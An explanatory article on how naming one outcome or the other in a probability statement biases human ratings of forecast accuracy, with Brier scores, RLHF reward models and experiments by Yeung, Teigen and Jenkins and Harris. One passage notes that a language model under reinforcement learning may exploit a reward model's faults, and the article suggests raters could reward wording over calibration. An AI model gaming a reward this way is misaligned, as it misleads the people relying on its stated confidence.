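# How the direction of an uncertainty statement biases human feedback on model calibration

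## What does it mean to state the same uncertainty in two directions?

A forecast about an event with two possible outcomes can name either of them. Suppose teams A and B play a match that cannot end in a draw, and a forecaster thinks A the likelier winner. The forecaster can put that belief in four ways:

- A has a 70% chance of winning.
- A has a 30% chance of losing.
- B has a 30% chance of winning.
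- B has a 70% chance of losing.

One team must win, so A loses exactly when B wins, and the two teams' chances of winning add up to 100%. Anyone who accepts one of these sentences must accept the other three, and a bettor would place the same bets based on any of them.

The choice between the two directions can matter because developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, and some of those answers state how sure the model is. If people judge a forecast differently depending on which outcome it mentions, that difference can affect the training, whatever the developers meant to reward.

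A probability statement's named outcome is the outcome it mentions. Two statements are complementary if they express the same belief but name opposite outcomes, such as "A has a 70% chance of winning" and "B has a 30% chance of winning". "B has a 70% chance of losing" only rewords the claim about A, because B losing and A winning are the same event.

All this assumes that there are exactly two outcomes. If the match could end in a draw, a 30% chance for B would leave A with less than 70%. Likewise, the complement of "70% that the capital of Australia is Canberra" is "30% that it is some other city", not "30% that it is Sydney", since the speaker may also consider Melbourne possible.

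### Three senses of "direction"

The direction of a statement can mean which outcome it names. It can also mean whether the wording points to that outcome happening (positive wording) or not happening (negative wording). "It is possible that A wins" and "it is not certain that A wins" name the same outcome, but "possible" draws attention to A winning and "not certain" to A failing to win. The four sentences about the match are all positively worded, including the two with a low number, because each gives the chance that its named outcome happens.

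Finally, direction can mean the side of 50% on which the number falls.

| Statement | Named outcome | Wording | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has a 70% chance of winning | A wins | positive | above 50% |
| B has a 70% chance of losing | A wins | positive | above 50% |
| A has a 30% chance of losing | B wins | positive | below 50% |
| B has a 30% chance of winning | B wins | positive | below 50% |
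| It is possible that A wins | A wins | positive | none |
| It is not certain that A wins | A wins | negative | none |

In the numerical rows, changing the named outcome also changes the size of the number. A forecaster who thinks team A is the favourite has to give a number below 50% when stating the chance that team B wins. An experimenter who compares complementary statements therefore varies both the outcome and the number, and needs to vary something else as well, such as which team goes on to win, to find out which of the two raters respond to.

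Numerical pairs are exactly equivalent, but verbal pairs are only roughly so. A lookup table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), pooled from earlier studies of how people translate such phrases into numbers, puts "possible" at 0.46 and "not certain" at 0.40. These averages are close, but individual interpretations vary widely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express uncertainty, cites findings that people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Negative wording also seems to add some vagueness. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites work by Smithson and colleagues in which negative phrases made people's numerical translations less precise, separately from any shift in the average.

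Numbers can be vague too. Ulmer and colleagues point out that listeners tend to hear multiples of five as approximations. The comparison still holds, because the complement of a round percentage is also round, so "70%" and "30%" sound equally approximate.

### Calibration

A speaker is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they state. Ulmer and colleagues formally define a model that predicts ŷ with confidence p̂ as calibrated if P(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂, where y is the true answer. For example, predictions made with a confidence of 0.45 should be right about 45% of the time.

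Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts. The two columns on the right show the same forecasts rewritten to name the opposite outcome.

| Stated chance | Number of forecasts | Named outcome happened | Frequency | Stated chance, rewritten | Frequency, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 50% |

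This forecaster is calibrated at 90% and at 70% but not at 60%, where the named outcome happened only half the time. Restating each forecast as the probability of the opposite outcome leaves the error the same size, so a 60% that was ten points too high becomes a 40% that is ten points too low.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. If it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. These forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. They describe the aim of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

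Calibration is also a property of a long record of forecasts. A failed 70% forecast is not by itself evidence of bad calibration, since three in ten such forecasts should fail. People giving feedback on a model normally see only one answer or a pair of answers, so the most they could do is score a single statement against what happened.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The standard way of doing that comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a score that would not tempt forecasters to play the system by announcing something other than what they believed. For a single event with two outcomes, the score in its common modern form is

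(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of the named outcome, and y is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives A a 70% chance scores 0.09 if A wins and 0.49 if A loses.

Now let the forecaster name the opposite outcome. The probability becomes 1 − p, the result becomes 1 − y, and the score becomes

((1 − p) − (1 − y))² = (y − p)² = (p − y)²

Complementary statements therefore always get the same Brier score. "A has a 70% chance of winning" and "B has a 30% chance of winning" both score 0.09 if A wins and 0.49 if B wins. Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, such as rain and no rain, on a scale from 0 to 2, so it doesn't matter which outcome the forecaster mentions. People's ratings of accuracy, however, do depend on which outcome is mentioned.

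The score also reflects sharpness, which calibration does not. Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

A scoring rule is proper if speakers get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Gneiting and Raftery write S(P, Q) for the expected reward of someone who states P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The Brier score is a penalty, so the inequality turns round, but the idea is the same. Someone who believes q and states p expects a penalty of

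q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The speaker cannot change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p = q. If the speaker's belief is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for honestly stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

If the grader uses the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square, the rule rewards exaggeration. An honest 70% then receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a claim of certainty receives 0.30.

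A proper scoring rule makes the honest probability the best one to report, but it can still favor naming one outcome over the other. Suppose a grader uses the Brier score but adds a bonus whenever the named outcome happens. Gneiting and Raftery note that a proper rule stays proper when one adds a term that depends only on the outcome, so once the speaker has settled which outcome to name, the honest probability still scores best on average. But a speaker who can choose which outcome to name will score better on average by naming the likelier one. Invariance between complementary statements is therefore a separate requirement, which the plain Brier score meets but the version with the bonus does not.

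Some evidence suggests that the plain scores feel wrong to the people who receive them. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes building an online program that trains people in calibration. On true-or-false questions, users expected to gain points when they had put more than 50% on the correct option and to lose points when they had put less. They were confused by the standard quadratic score, a close relative of the Brier score, which gives positive points for putting about 29% or more on the correct option. This evidence comes from user testing, not a controlled experiment, and concerns people's own scores. Still, it suggests that many people sort a forecast into right or wrong before they look at how far off it was.

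### How human judgements train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method for using such judgements to change a language model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect human judgements of its answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

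Raters can either score a single answer, for example from 1 to 5, or choose between two answers to the same question. Developers mostly train on choices. They can turn scores into choices by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. When raters have recorded how strongly they prefer an answer, Lambert says, developers usually discard that detail and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

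To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly between the two answers. A lead of one point means that they choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that the absolute level of the scores has no meaning, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions.

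A reward model scores the text of an answer, given the question. "A 70% chance that A wins" and "a 30% chance that B wins" contain the same information, but they are different texts, and the formula allows them to have different scores. If raters shown both were to pick the statement about A 73% of the time, the fitted scores would differ by about one point.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the standard procedure gives a preference held with 51% confidence the same label as one held with 99%. Collecting many raters' choices on similar pairs can recover some of the difference, because raters with weak preferences often disagree. But when most raters share a weak preference, it looks like a strong one.

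In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise the average reward of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and without some restraint the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's faults instead of improving.

### What the rater knows

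Ordinary answers involve a choice of direction, just as forecasts do. A language model asked for the capital of Australia might reply "I'm 70% sure it's Canberra" or "there's a 30% chance it isn't Canberra". The "isn't" is part of the named outcome, and the wording is positive in both replies. The capital is already settled, so the "outcome" is whether Canberra is the right answer. Because it is, both replies get a Brier score of 0.09.

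A rater who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra can compare each reply with the truth and see that one gives 70% to a true claim while the other gives 30% to a false one. A rater who doesn't know the capital can't make that comparison or calculate a Brier score, and can judge only the statement's wording, the size of its number, and how plausible it sounds. Findings about one group of raters may therefore not apply to the other, and an experiment on one group can miss an effect that is strong in the other.

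Feedback on language models comes from both groups, often with no record of which. In mathematics and similar fields, developers can check answers automatically, so the preferred answer can be the correct one. Elsewhere, Lambert warns, the answer a rater chooses is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Liu and colleagues print a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, that shows how hard it is to tell afterwards which group a rater was in. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and adds that political positions can change. The rater may have known that Ramaphosa was right, or may have liked the fuller and more careful answer without knowing.

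The Canberra example also differs from the football match because it usually presents both outcomes. "There's a 30% chance it isn't" normally follows an answer, as in "It's Canberra, though there's a 30% chance it isn't", whereas each sentence about the match mentions only one outcome. Some formats don't allow the low number. In the training program that Greenberg describes, users pick an answer and then state their confidence in it, and the program accepts nothing below the level of a random guess, which is 50% when there are two options. Judgements collected this way contain no complementary statements to compare.

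## Once the outcome is known, do people rate a forecast by the outcome it named?

Saiwing Yeung suspected that people who know how a match ended judge a forecast by checking whether the outcome it mentions happened, and give too little weight to the probability attached to it. They would then rate complementary statements differently, even though the two have the same Brier score. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, tested this in seven experiments with 722 usable sets of answers. All seven had results in the direction Yeung expected, though not on every measure.

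A statement is congruent if the outcome it names happened and incongruent if it did not. If team B beats team A, "B has a 30% chance of winning" is congruent and "A has a 70% chance of winning" is incongruent, even though both express the same forecast. A congruent statement can still be a very poor forecast, such as one that gave B a 1% chance. The congruency effect is people's tendency to rate a congruent statement as more accurate than its incongruent equivalent.

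### A football game that the underdog won

Yeung recruited most of the participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 112 people imagined chatting before class with another student about an upcoming college football game. Half read that the student gave University B a 30% chance of winning, and the other half read that the student gave University A a 70% chance. Everyone then learned that B had won, so both statements had a Brier score of 0.49.

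Yeung first asked participants whether the prediction was wrong. Of the 56 who had read the congruent statement, 12 (21%) said yes, compared with 29 of the 56 (52%) who had read the incongruent one. Participants then rated the prediction's accuracy on a 9-point scale from "extremely inaccurate" to "extremely accurate". The average rating was 4.91 for the congruent statement and 3.34 for the incongruent one.

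That gap is 0.97 times the standard deviation of the ratings. This ratio is called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.8 or more is large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rater of the congruent statement would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen rater of the incongruent one about three times in four.

Yeung tested whether the effect arises because people find it easier to match two sentences about the same university. Some participants were told that "University A lost to University B" and others that "University B defeated University A". The wording of the result made no detectable difference. Forecasts also did not get better ratings when the forecast and the result had the same university as their subject (4.05, against 4.20 when the subjects differed). The effect did not detectably depend on how much people said they knew about football.

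Six of the seven experiments used a rating scale. These are the averages:

| Experiment | People | Scale | Congruent | Incongruent | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: football, United States | 112 | 1–9 | 4.91 | 3.34 | 0.97 |
| 1B: basketball, Beijing | 75 | 1–9 | 5.55 | 4.00 | 1.02 |
| 2: football, "was it right?" | 78 | 1–9 | 5.05 | 3.39 | 0.88 |
| 3: election, four wordings | 133 | 1–9 | 4.32 | 2.42 | 0.96 |
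| 4: student vote, both outcomes | 124 | 1–7 | 4.84 | 3.27 | 0.96 |
| 6: election, first rating | 115 | 1–7 | 3.29 | 2.07 | 0.81 |
| 6: election, after seeing both wordings | 115 | 1–7 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.53 |

For the Beijing experiment, Yeung translated the football story into Chinese, changed the sport to basketball and ran the study in a university laboratory. The gap in ratings was about the same as in the United States. On the yes-or-no question, 5 of 31 people (16%) said the congruent statement was wrong, and 14 of 44 (32%) said the incongruent one was. In a sample this small, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

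The sample was small because 62 of the 137 recruits (45%) failed an attention test. In the online version, described in an earlier conference paper, *Framing effects in evaluation of accuracy of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2013), participants were asked to name their favourite sport, but the end of the instructions told them to type an unrelated word instead. Participants took the test before they read the forecast, so the forecast's wording cannot have affected who failed. Still, the Beijing result describes only the more careful half of the recruits.

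Asking whether a prediction was "wrong" might have influenced the ratings that followed, so in the second experiment Yeung asked a new group whether the football prediction was right. For the congruent statement, 22 of 40 people (55%) said yes, compared with 8 of 38 (21%) for the incongruent one. The difference between the two wordings was about as large as before.

The two American football experiments also suggest that many people do not judge every forecast as either right or wrong. In the first, 79% declined to call the congruent statement wrong, but in the second only 55% called it right. For the incongruent statement, the figures were 48% and 21%. The experiments used different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but about a quarter of raters seem to have thought the forecast was neither right nor wrong. That is a sensible view of a single 70% forecast that fails, though the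 wording still affected how people judged it.

### Before the football game, a real election

Yeung's conference paper also reports a pilot study that the longer paper leaves out. A few weeks after Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney in the 2012 US presidential election, 82 people read about a polling company that had given either Romney a 20% chance of winning or Obama an 80% chance. Yeung asked whether the company would have been wrong if Romney had won. About 40% said yes for the Romney statement and 52% for the Obama statement, but the difference was not significant. The accuracy ratings did differ, at 4.58 for the Romney statement and 3.17 for the Obama statement (d = 0.71).

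The pilot is hard to interpret. The accuracy question came straight after the imagined Romney victory but did not restate that he had won, so some people may have judged the company against the real result. Those people had reason to favour the Obama statement, so any such confusion probably made the effect look smaller. Most participants were also Democrats, although their politics had little relation to their ratings. After that, Yeung used invented stories so that readers would not care who won.

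The pilot was also the only one of these studies in which participants rated how useful the forecast was. They again rated the Romney statement higher (4.30 against 3.45), but the gap was smaller than for accuracy and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). When people choose between two answers from a language model, they probably have something closer to usefulness than accuracy in mind, so it is a pity that Yeung did not ask about it again.

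### Four ways to say the same thing

The football statements differed in which university they mentioned, and both were about winning. In the third experiment, Yeung also used statements about losing. Participants read about an election in a small European country that only the NRT or the CTS party could win. A polling company had made one of these forecasts:

- CTS had a 20% chance of winning.
- NRT had a 20% chance of losing.
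- CTS had an 80% chance of losing.
- NRT had an 80% chance of winning.

CTS won, which made the 20% statements congruent and the 80% statements incongruent. All four statements had the same Brier score, 0.64, but the congruent ones received an average rating of 4.32 and the incongruent ones 2.42. Whether the forecast was about the winning or the losing party made no detectable difference. People seem to respond to the event a forecast describes, regardless of which party and verb it uses to describe it.

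Yeung then compared the lower-rated congruent statement (3.72) with the higher-rated incongruent one (2.72), the pairing least favourable to the hypothesis. The one-point difference just missed significance (p = 0.067). In every other pairing of a congruent with an incongruent statement, the ratings differed significantly. With only about 30 people for each, the experiment cannot show whether the effect is equally strong for all four wordings.

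### Separating the named outcome from the number

In all the results so far, the less likely side won, so the congruent statement always had the low number (20% or 30%) and the incongruent one the high number (70% or 80%). People could have given the same ratings if they ignored the named outcome and were harsher on forecasters who sounded more confident.

Yeung addressed this in the fourth experiment by varying the outcome. Participants imagined another student predicting the result of a close vote on a proposition about student bus passes. The student said there was either a 70% chance that it would pass or a 30% chance that it would fail. About half the participants learned that it had passed, and the rest that it had failed. They rated the prediction's accuracy, this time on a 7-point scale. On a new page, they rated it again, supposing that the vote had gone the other way.

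| Statement | Result | Named outcome happened? | Brier score | Rating, actual result | Rating, imagined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% pass | passed | yes | 0.09 | 5.97 | 5.49 |
| 30% fail | passed | no | 0.09 | 3.79 | 4.00 |
| 70% pass | failed | no | 0.49 | 2.64 | 2.74 |
| 30% fail | failed | yes | 0.49 | 3.74 | 4.07 |

"30% fail" was rated higher when the proposition failed, as the earlier experiments would suggest, but "70% pass" was rated higher when it passed, even though it had the higher number. Neither a dislike of high numbers nor a liking for them can explain both results. People favored the statement that named the actual outcome, and the difference was largest (more than two points out of seven) when the proposition passed.

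This makes the student vote the most important of the seven experiments. It is also the only one in which the likelier outcome happened. If the congruency effect appeared only when forecasts failed, it would matter much less for a forecaster who is usually right.

Ratings of "30% fail" averaged about 3.9 whether the proposition passed or failed, even though the Brier score was 0.09 for a pass and 0.49 for a failure. Ratings of "70% pass" were about three points lower when the proposition failed than when it passed.

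This could happen if naming the outcome that happened adds c points to a rating and having the better Brier score adds a points. When the proposition passes instead of failing, "70% pass" gains both, so a + c is about 3. "30% fail" gains a but loses c, so a − c is about 0. Both a and c are then about 1.5 points, so naming the right outcome raised the rating about as much as giving that outcome a 70% chance instead of a 30% chance.

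This assumes that the two influences add up, which four averages cannot establish. Perhaps people instead took "30% fail" as noncommittal and gave it a middling rating whatever happened. But ratings of "30% fail" varied more (standard deviations of 1.55 to 1.75) than ratings of "70% pass" (1.02 to 1.39). That would fit some people judging by the named outcome and others by the probability, with their opposite reactions cancelling out in the average.

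Yeung says that the congruency effect was stronger for "70% pass" than for "30% fail". This effect is the difference between a statement's ratings when its named outcome happened and when it did not, so it also includes the change in the Brier score. A fair comparison keeps the result of the vote the same and changes only the wording. All four such comparisons significantly favoured the congruent statement.

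Averaged over both outcomes, "70% pass" received a rating of 4.2 and "30% fail" received 3.9, which was not a significant difference. Yeung concludes that the effect appears only when looking at a particular outcome. But the average gives passing and failing equal weight, while a forecaster who believes the chance of passing is 70% expects passing more often than failing.

### Choosing between two forecasters

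Only in the fifth experiment did Yeung ask people to choose between two forecasters, which is closer to the kind of feedback that developers mostly use. The 85 participants played the part of an investment analyst comparing the predictions that two subordinates had made a year earlier about a company called Acme. Each subordinate had made two flat predictions, such as that Acme would expand into the European Union, and one with a probability:

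- Analyst A said that there was an 80% chance that Acme would become a public company.
- Analyst B said that there was a 15% chance that Acme would not become a public company.

Acme did not become public, and one of each analyst's flat predictions came true. Analyst A had left a 20% chance that Acme would not become public and Analyst B only 15%, so A's forecast had the better Brier score (0.64, against 0.72). Yet 56 of the 85 people (66%) said that B had made the better predictions. This goes beyond rating equivalent statements differently, because B's score was slightly worse.

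The flat predictions may have encouraged people to count hits. Yeung included them to make the comparison look less contrived, but people can only judge flat predictions by whether they came true. Anyone who kept counting through the third prediction would have given B two hits and A one. People might count less if every prediction came with a probability.

The result also depended heavily on which analyst people read about first. When the congruent analyst came first, 35 people chose that analyst and 9 chose the other. When the incongruent analyst came first, they split 21 to 20. People did not prefer the better forecast in either order. Yeung gives no firm explanation for the order effect. Anyone collecting choices between complementary statements would need to vary their order.

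Yeung considered whether people were punishing Analyst A because "80%" made A look overconfident, so participants also said which analyst seemed more confident. Of those who had chosen the congruent analyst, 57% thought the incongruent one was more confident, compared with 62% of those who had chosen the incongruent analyst. If people had been punishing confidence, the first figure should have been higher. However, a forced choice from 85 people is a weak test. In the conference paper, Yeung was more cautious and wrote that perceived overconfidence might play a small part.

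People with stronger number skills were less likely to choose the congruent analyst. On an eight-question numeracy test, those who chose the congruent analyst averaged 4.43 correct answers, and those who chose the incongruent one averaged 5.41. Yeung's breakdown by score covers 84 of the 85 participants. Of the 52 who got five or fewer right, 41 chose the congruent analyst. Of the 32 who got six or seven, 14 did, so even this more numerate group only slightly favoured the incongruent analyst's better forecast. Self-reported knowledge of stock trading or technology made no detectable difference.

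### Telling people that the wordings are equivalent

People might rate the two statements alike if they noticed that both mean the same thing, so Yeung pointed this out in the last experiment. Each of the 115 participants read that a friend had given either the NRT party a 20% chance of winning an election or the CTS party an 80% chance. After reading that NRT had won, they rated the accuracy of the prediction. Yeung then showed them the other wording, explained that it expressed the same prediction because only two parties could win, and asked whether they agreed that the two were logically the same.

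Most people agreed that the statements were the same, and 85 of the 115 (74%) chose one of the two strongest levels of agreement on a 7-point scale. Sixteen disagreed or were neutral, but 3 of them then explained why the statements were the same. Yeung checked the 16 explanations for signs that people had read "80%" as "at least 80%", which would have made the statements different, and found none. Five of the 16 brought up minor parties, which the story ruled out.

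Participants then re-rated the wording they had seen first. Ratings of the congruent statement fell from 3.29 to 3.00, and ratings of the incongruent one rose from 2.07 to 2.30. Cohen's d fell from 0.81 to 0.53. A brief explanation therefore removed a little over 40% of the gap in ratings.

The meaning of the remaining gap is less clear. Yeung takes it as evidence that the effect survives when people know that the wordings are equivalent. But participants had given their first rating only a few questions earlier, and 67 of the 115 (58%) gave the same rating again, so some may have wanted to be consistent. A better test would explain the equivalence before asking for any rating, or ask people to rate both wordings side by side. The second comparison also includes all 115 participants, including those who did not accept that the statements were the same. Comparing only the 85 who clearly agreed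 would have been more informative.

The participants did not think the wording had affected them much. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), they put its influence on their own ratings at 2.55 on average and guessed 3.30 for a friend. Asking raters whether a phrase has swayed them is therefore unlikely to reveal the bias.

### A wider range of probabilities

Yeung's forecasts were between 15% and 30%, or between 70% and 80%. A later poster by Yeung, also called *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, covers the range from 2% to 98%. Each participant read one of nine percentages, given as the NRT party's chance of winning or of losing, and then read that the party had won.

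If people were judging the probability, ratings should have risen with the stated chance of winning and fallen with the stated chance of losing. But the ratings of the "losing" statements did not fall steadily as that chance rose. Yeung calls this initial evidence that the congruency effect comes mainly from how people treat incongruent statements. That would fit the flat ratings of "30% fail" when the proposition passed, but the poster shows these results only as a graph, without a sample size or a statistical test. The poster also reports the election experiments with four wordings and with Chris's prediction again, with identical figures, so it does not count as a replication.

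### How far the evidence reaches

Yeung's results are very unlikely to be due to chance, because the effect was large in every rating experiment, including one in another language and country. But all the experiments come from one author, and no other team appears to have published a direct replication with numerical statements.

The nearest independent support comes from *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2020), which compared positively and negatively worded verbal phrases. People saw communicators as less credible and less correct when the direction of the phrase did not match what happened, whether or not the outcome was the expected one. This makes it more plausible that a match with the outcome affects how people judge a forecast. But Jenkins and Harris varied the wording, while Yeung varied the named outcome, and one effect could exist without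 the other.

Yeung's participants also judged forecasts in conditions that made careless judgement easy. They read a few sentences about an invented event in which they had no stake, and earned only 15 US cents for the football experiment and 40 cents for the election experiment with four wordings. Some people who rate AI answers also work quickly for small sums, so their conditions may be similar. An expert checking a medical or legal answer has more reason to think about what the probability meant.

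It is unclear whether expertise reduces the effect. Knowing about football or stock trading did not, though participants rated their own knowledge. People who were good with numbers were somewhat less susceptible. Professional forecasters who use scoring rules every day might show a much weaker effect, but nobody appears to have tested them, and Yeung lists experts among the groups still to study.

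Every participant also judged a forecaster on a single probability, and may have relied on the named outcome because they had little else to go on. With fifty forecasts from the same source, people could check how often the 70% forecasts came true. Or they could just count how often the named outcome happened, which would make a forecaster who usually named the less likely outcome look bad even if they were well calibrated. Yeung's experiments didn't test which method people would use.

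The forecasters in these stories were students, a friend, analysts and a polling company, not AI systems. People may expect more precision from a machine, or hold a failed prediction against it more strongly, and either could change the size of the effect. A language model's answer also usually includes reasons, other facts and a certain tone, which compete with the probability for the rater's attention.

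## Do "possible" and "not certain" earn different ratings?

Yeung's participants judged forecasts that gave a number. Everyday forecasts mostly use words, and the speaker can choose positive wording, such as "possible", or negative wording, such as "not certain". In the 1980s the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen found that this choice can matter more to listeners than the probability they think the speaker has in mind.

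Teigen made up two economic forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Teigen asked one group which forecaster had the higher probability in mind, and two thirds chose the second. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a talk that looks back on this work, Teigen (2025) says they took "not quite certain" to mean less than 100% but more than 50%, perhaps 70%. Another group imagined that the price had reached $20 and judged which forecaster was more right. Two thirds of them chose the one who had said "possible".

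If the price reached $20, the forecaster who thought this more likely made the better forecast. If "not quite certain" meant 70% and "possible" meant 40%, the Brier scores would be 0.09 and 0.36, and most people preferred the forecast with the worse score. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody directly contradicted themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least one person in three would have given both answers, because the two majorities must overlap.

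The lookup table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* gives plain "not certain" a slightly lower probability than "possible", but someone who is "not quite certain" sounds nearly sure. By including "quite", Teigen could compare a negative phrase that conveys a high probability with a positive phrase that conveys a lower one, and see whether people went by direction or probability.

### Testing which way a phrase points

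In the 1990s Teigen and Wibecke Brun devised a test of a phrase's direction, in which people complete a sentence with a reason. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ...", people give reasons the price would rise, such as growing demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because ...", they mention new oil fields or plentiful supply. A phrase is positive if people complete it with reasons for the named outcome, and negative if they give reasons against it.

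The test classifies a phrase without requiring anyone to estimate the probability it expresses. People agree much more about a phrase's direction than about its probability. For instance, they agree that "possible" is positive and "uncertain" is negative. Teigen adds that positive phrases are more varied than negative ones and that speakers use them more often.

Direction also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is welcome. "A high risk of death" is positively worded because it points to the death happening.

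A language model asked about Australia's capital might say "it's possibly Canberra" or "I'm not certain it's Canberra". Raters who know that Canberra is right, and who judge as Teigen's participants did, would prefer the first answer. If the model had proposed Sydney instead, they would prefer "I'm not certain it's Sydney". However, the forecasters in Teigen's example and in all the experiments that follow were human.

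### Four phrases for a flood

Jenkins and Harris tested the idea on 436 people with a story about a river in flood. An expert gave the chance that the floodwater would extend 7 km, using one of four phrases or a numerical range. Participants rated how much they trusted the expert and how expert the person seemed, and the researchers averaged the two ratings to measure credibility. Participants then learned how far the water had gone, rated the expert again, and rated how correct the prediction was and how surprising they found the outcome.

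Jenkins and Harris used pilot studies to choose two pairs of phrases with similar numerical meanings. The water reached 7 km when the phrase expressed a low probability and fell short when it expressed a high one, so the outcome was always the one the forecast implied was less likely. The squared errors in the table assume that each phrase meant its average number.

| Phrase | Wording | Average meaning | Did the water reach 7 km? | Did the direction match? | Squared error |
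|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small chance | positive | 30.5% | yes | yes | 0.48 |
| doubtful | negative | 25% | yes | no | 0.56 |
| not entirely definite | negative | 70% | no | yes | 0.49 |
| good chance | positive | 80% | no | no | 0.64 |

A phrase's direction matches the outcome if the phrase is positive and the event happens, or if it is negative and the event does not. Jenkins and Harris call this match congruence. It is different from whether the event mentioned in the forecast happens. For example, the water did reach 7 km, but a forecast that this was "doubtful" was still incongruent because "doubtful" is a negative phrase.

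Participants rated the prediction as less correct when its direction did not match the outcome, in both pairs, and the difference was larger in the high-probability pair. Credibility also fell further after a mismatch, but only in the high-probability pair. Participants found the outcome more surprising after a mismatch. Jenkins and Harris suggest that the effect was smaller in the low-probability pair because "small chance" is ambiguous, with "chance" pointing to the event happening and "small" pointing the other way.

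The last column of the table suggests that accuracy, rather than direction, could explain the correctness ratings. In both pairs, the phrase with the wrong direction also had an average meaning further from the outcome, so it deserved a somewhat lower rating. The difference in squared error was about 0.08 in the low-probability pair and 0.15 in the high-probability pair, where the ratings also differed more. People who converted each phrase to its average number and scored it fairly would have produced the same pattern of ratings without considering direction.

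Jenkins and Harris also found the effect with the likelier outcome, but changing the outcome does not by itself answer the objection. In both pairs above, the positive phrase conveys a higher probability, so it is closer to the truth when the event happens and further from it when it doesn't. A cleaner test would use phrases that convey the same probability, or a pair in which the phrase with the wrong direction is more accurate.

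Teigen's oil forecasters meet the second condition. Most people thought "not quite certain" meant the higher probability, so it should have been the better forecast when the price reached $20, but people still favored the other one. Two experiments in *Verbal probabilities* (Teigen and Brun, 2003) meet the first condition. People rated positive phrases as more correct when the event happened, even where the positive and negative phrases seemed to convey the same probability. Part of the difference Jenkins and Harris saw may therefore be deserved, but that can't explain the effect in general.

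Teigen and Brun also found that speakers do not choose between positive and negative phrases on probability alone. Describing a course by how many students it would admit led people to use positive phrases, while describing it by how many it would reject led them to use negative ones. If language models behave similarly, the wording of a user's question could affect the direction of the answer, and so its rating, even if the model's probability estimate stayed the same.

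### "Unlikely" against "20%"

A percentage has a direction too, though a weaker one. "A 20% chance of flooding" mentions only the flooding and leaves listeners to work out the 80% chance of no flooding. In 2000, Teigen and Brun tried their completion test on percentages. People mostly gave reasons for the event when the percentage was high, and did so about half the time at 30%. A low percentage is more ambiguous than "possible", but more positive than "unlikely", which points to the event not happening. If direction affects ratings, someone who said "20%" should get a higher rating than someone who said "unlikely" when the event happens.

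That is what Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, found. In their first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described the chance that the lava would extend 3.5 km in one of four ways:

- "unlikely"
- "20% likelihood"
- "unlikely (20% likelihood)"
- "20% likelihood (unlikely)"

The lava went further than 3.5 km. The volcanologist lost credibility with all four versions of the forecast, least with the number alone and most with the word alone. People's ratings of how correct the forecast was followed the same order. The researchers got the same results on both measures from a further 300 people. Across all three experiments, they found no robust difference in credibility between the formats before people learned the outcome.

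The order of the word and number in the mixed versions may also matter. The version that began with "unlikely" did significantly worse than the plain number on both measures, and the version that began with the number received significantly higher correctness ratings than the plain word. But Jenkins and colleagues report no significant difference between the two mixed versions, so this evidence for an order effect is indirect.

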